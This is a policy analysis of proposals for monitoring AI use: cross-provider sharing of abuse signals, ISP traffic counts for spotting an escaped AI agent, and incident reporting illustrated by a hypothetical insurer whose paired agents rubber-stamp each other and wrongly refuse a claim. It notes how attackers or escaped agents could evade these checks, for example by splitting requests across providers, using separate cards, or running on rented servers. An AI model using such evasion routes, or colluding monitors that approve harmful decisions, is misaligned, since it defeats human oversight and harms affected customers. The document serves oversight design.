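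Under the proposal, providers would share signs of unusual activity with independent monitors without handing over commercially sensitive data. Suppose every provider investigates accounts that send more than 10,000 requests a day. An attacker who sends 9,000 a day to each of four providers escapes notice, although the total is 36,000. If the attacker paid with the same card each time, the providers could send a fingerprint of the card number to the monitor, which would see the match. A computer can easily guess card numbers, so an intermediary would need to hold a secret key for making the fingerprints. An attacker who used a different card for each provider would evade this check.

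The main objection is that companies will not take part. One of the specialists called voluntary sharing of AI safety data "deeply unlikely" and thought only regulation would work. Bollinger and colleagues say elsewhere that regulators need powers to obtain private data, but they recommend a voluntary scheme with incentives because they think compulsory disclosure has little chance in the current political climate. They argue to companies that providers see suspicious patterns they have no mandate to investigate, and that independent monitors with that mandate lack the data.

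Banks have a stronger financial reason to join a warning scheme than AI providers do, which weakens the comparison between them. A bank often has to refund a customer who loses money to fraud, so a warning from a competitor can save it money. Even with that incentive, the banking schemes took years to build. An AI provider seldom pays for the damage when somebody uses its model to attack another company. Unless the law makes providers bear more of that cost, their main reasons to join will be reputation and the hope of avoiding stricter rules.

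Sharing also spreads mistakes. If one provider wrongly flags a security researcher, four companies might close the researcher's accounts. The scheme should therefore treat a match as a reason to investigate. It should also delete old warnings and let people appeal. These safeguards would slow the response to a real attacker, but an innocent person banned from every major AI service could lose their work.

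### Counting AI traffic under British law

Bollinger and colleagues also suggest that the UK study whether internet providers' existing records could reveal patterns in AI use. Providers would collect the records, and researchers or officials would receive anonymous totals. An unusual rise in traffic to AI services might prompt an investigation. The proposal is attractive because it might not need a new law.

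They overstate British law when they say it already requires internet providers to keep a year of records. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can order a particular operator to retain certain communications data for up to 12 months, if a judicial commissioner approves and the order is necessary for a purpose such as national security, fighting serious crime or public safety. A government might argue that finding an escaped agent is a matter of public safety, but it would have more trouble justifying a study of how many households use chatbots under any of the permitted purposes.

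One of the specialists, a cybersecurity director, observed that agents that depend on the most capable models have to send their requests to a small number of providers, and therefore called monitoring traffic to those providers "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". This can work well on a network whose owner knows what traffic to expect. For example, if an insurer's server only stores old claims, a single connection from it to an AI company is suspicious. A national total has no such baseline, and Bollinger and colleagues accept that ordinary use is now too common for volume alone to be a reliable sign.

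Suppose an internet provider serves a million households, and each exchanges 20 messages a day with AI services, for a total of 20 million exchanges a day. An escaped agent sending one request every second would add 86,400, or about 0.4 per cent, which normal variation between days of the week could easily hide. The agent might not appear in the total at all if it ran on a rented server, because its requests would travel between data centres without crossing any household's connection. Like other network monitoring, the total would also miss some AI use, such as that on local models.

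Privacy protection makes the search harder still. Suppose the internet provider publishes the number of households that contacted an AI service each day. Differential privacy, a common method for protecting people in statistics, adds random noise so that no one household can change the published result by much. A number called ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller ε protects people more. When each household can change a count by at most one, a standard form of this noise has:

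typical error = √2 / ε

With ε at 0.1, the typical error is about 14 households, which is small enough in a count of 200,000 that officials could still see whether AI use was growing. But the noise is designed to hide whether any particular household is in the count, and officials searching for one escaped agent would need that information. To investigate an unusual total, they would have to go back to the identifiable records, which would break the promise of anonymity.

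Bollinger and colleagues can reply that they propose only a cheap first test of whether the signal is useful, and such a test seems reasonable for measuring adoption. One internet provider could count connections for a month, and researchers could compare the result with a survey of the same area. The provider could count each connection as it happened and then discard the details, so it would not need year-old records. Keeping records would mainly make it possible to trace a connection to a named subscriber, which a study of adoption does not require.

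### From an unexpected agent to a safer model

Information about use can improve a model only if it reaches someone who can test and change the model. Suppose the insurer has approved an agent for drafting letters. Software on its laptops finds that a developer has connected two copies of the agent to the claims system. One copy decides small claims and the other checks its decisions, but the checker reads the first copy's reasoning and almost always agrees. Another tool then sends the letter. The two copies refuse a valid claim, and an employee notices the mistake the same day and pays the claim.

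| Step | Can it happen today? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer finds the set-up | Yes, if its software reads agents' settings | A general duty to look for agents |
| The insurer describes it without customers' data | Yes, in its own words | A duty to report near misses, and a shared format |
| Somebody combines reports from many firms | Partly, through voluntary incident databases | A recipient with a duty to investigate, and a shared format |
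| The provider and a regulator receive the result | Yes, if somebody sends it | A duty to send it, and a clear recipient for cases below the level of a serious incident |
| The provider tests the model in that set-up | Yes | A duty to test set-ups that others report |
| The provider changes safeguards or permitted uses | Yes, for models it runs itself | A duty to act on such reports and to tell the firms that sent them |

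The report would need to list the model and version, each copy's tools and permissions, and the actions that required a person's approval. It should also include how many such set-ups the insurer found and what went wrong. It would not need the customer's name or medical history. If the developer had reached the model through a relay, the insurer might not know the version, and the provider might then test the wrong one.

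Combining reports matters because one firm may see too little. Suppose the pair makes a serious mistake in one of every 200 runs, and each insurer runs it 20 times a month. A single insurer has only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing a mistake that month, and any mistake it did see would look like a minor slip. Forty insurers would run the pair 800 times and should expect about four mistakes, with a 98 per cent chance of at least one.

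Current rules handle small incidents and near misses badly. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, which found that neither law required reports of near misses or had a way to combine related incidents that were too small to report separately. Schwab and colleagues found the same gaps in the twenty jurisdictions they studied, where many reporting duties come from older laws written for other purposes. Voluntary databases help somewhat, and the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. But Bollinger and colleagues point out that neither governments nor companies have committed to investigate what people file there.

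Two candidates could receive the reports. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the EU's AI Office, or another central body, pool the information that the Act already produces. Bollinger and colleagues want a new international monitoring body, independent of AI companies, which they think would need about $50 million for its first two or three years. The AI Office can order the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict or withdraw it. An independent body could not, but insurers might be more willing to report their mistakes to it. It could combine the reports and pass the result to the AI Office without the insurers' names.

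Once the provider has the combined report, it can rebuild the set-up on isolated machines with invented claims. If the mistake happens once in 200 runs, the provider needs about 600 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Showing that a remedy works takes more runs. By the 3/n rule, another 600 runs without a mistake would show only that the rate is below about one in 200, which was the rate before the remedy. Showing that it has fallen below one in 2,000 would take about 6,000 runs without a mistake.

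EU law already requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, but no rule requires a new test after a report from forty insurers. Ansari points out that thresholds based on training compute place no duties on how a model is later run, so connecting two copies of a model would not trigger a new test either. A government institute could do the testing instead, but Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in their sample lacked the power to act on its results.

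The provider might then require a person's approval before an agent sends a letter refusing a claim, or forbid customers from using one copy of a model as the only check on another. It could enforce the first rule only where it controls the agent's software, and might struggle to detect breaches of the second. If the insurers were running an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer could only publish a warning and perhaps a safer version. Stein and colleagues cite research which found that incident reporting in healthcare works best when it leads to standard corrective actions, which suggests that responding to reports deserves as much attention as the reporting itself.

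Insurers may still prefer not to report a wrongful refusal, because the report could help a customer sue. To encourage reporting, a law could prevent regulators and courts from using the report itself against a firm that files it promptly. The customer could still rely on the original claim and the refusal letter. The protection should not apply to a firm that keeps using the set-up after learning that it is unsafe.

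A few months after the change, the forty insurers could check their laptops again. If fewer agents were sending refusals without approval, the new rule might have worked, or some developers might have moved the same set-up to a local model, where the provider's rule does not apply. The insurers would therefore need to look for agents running on local models as well.
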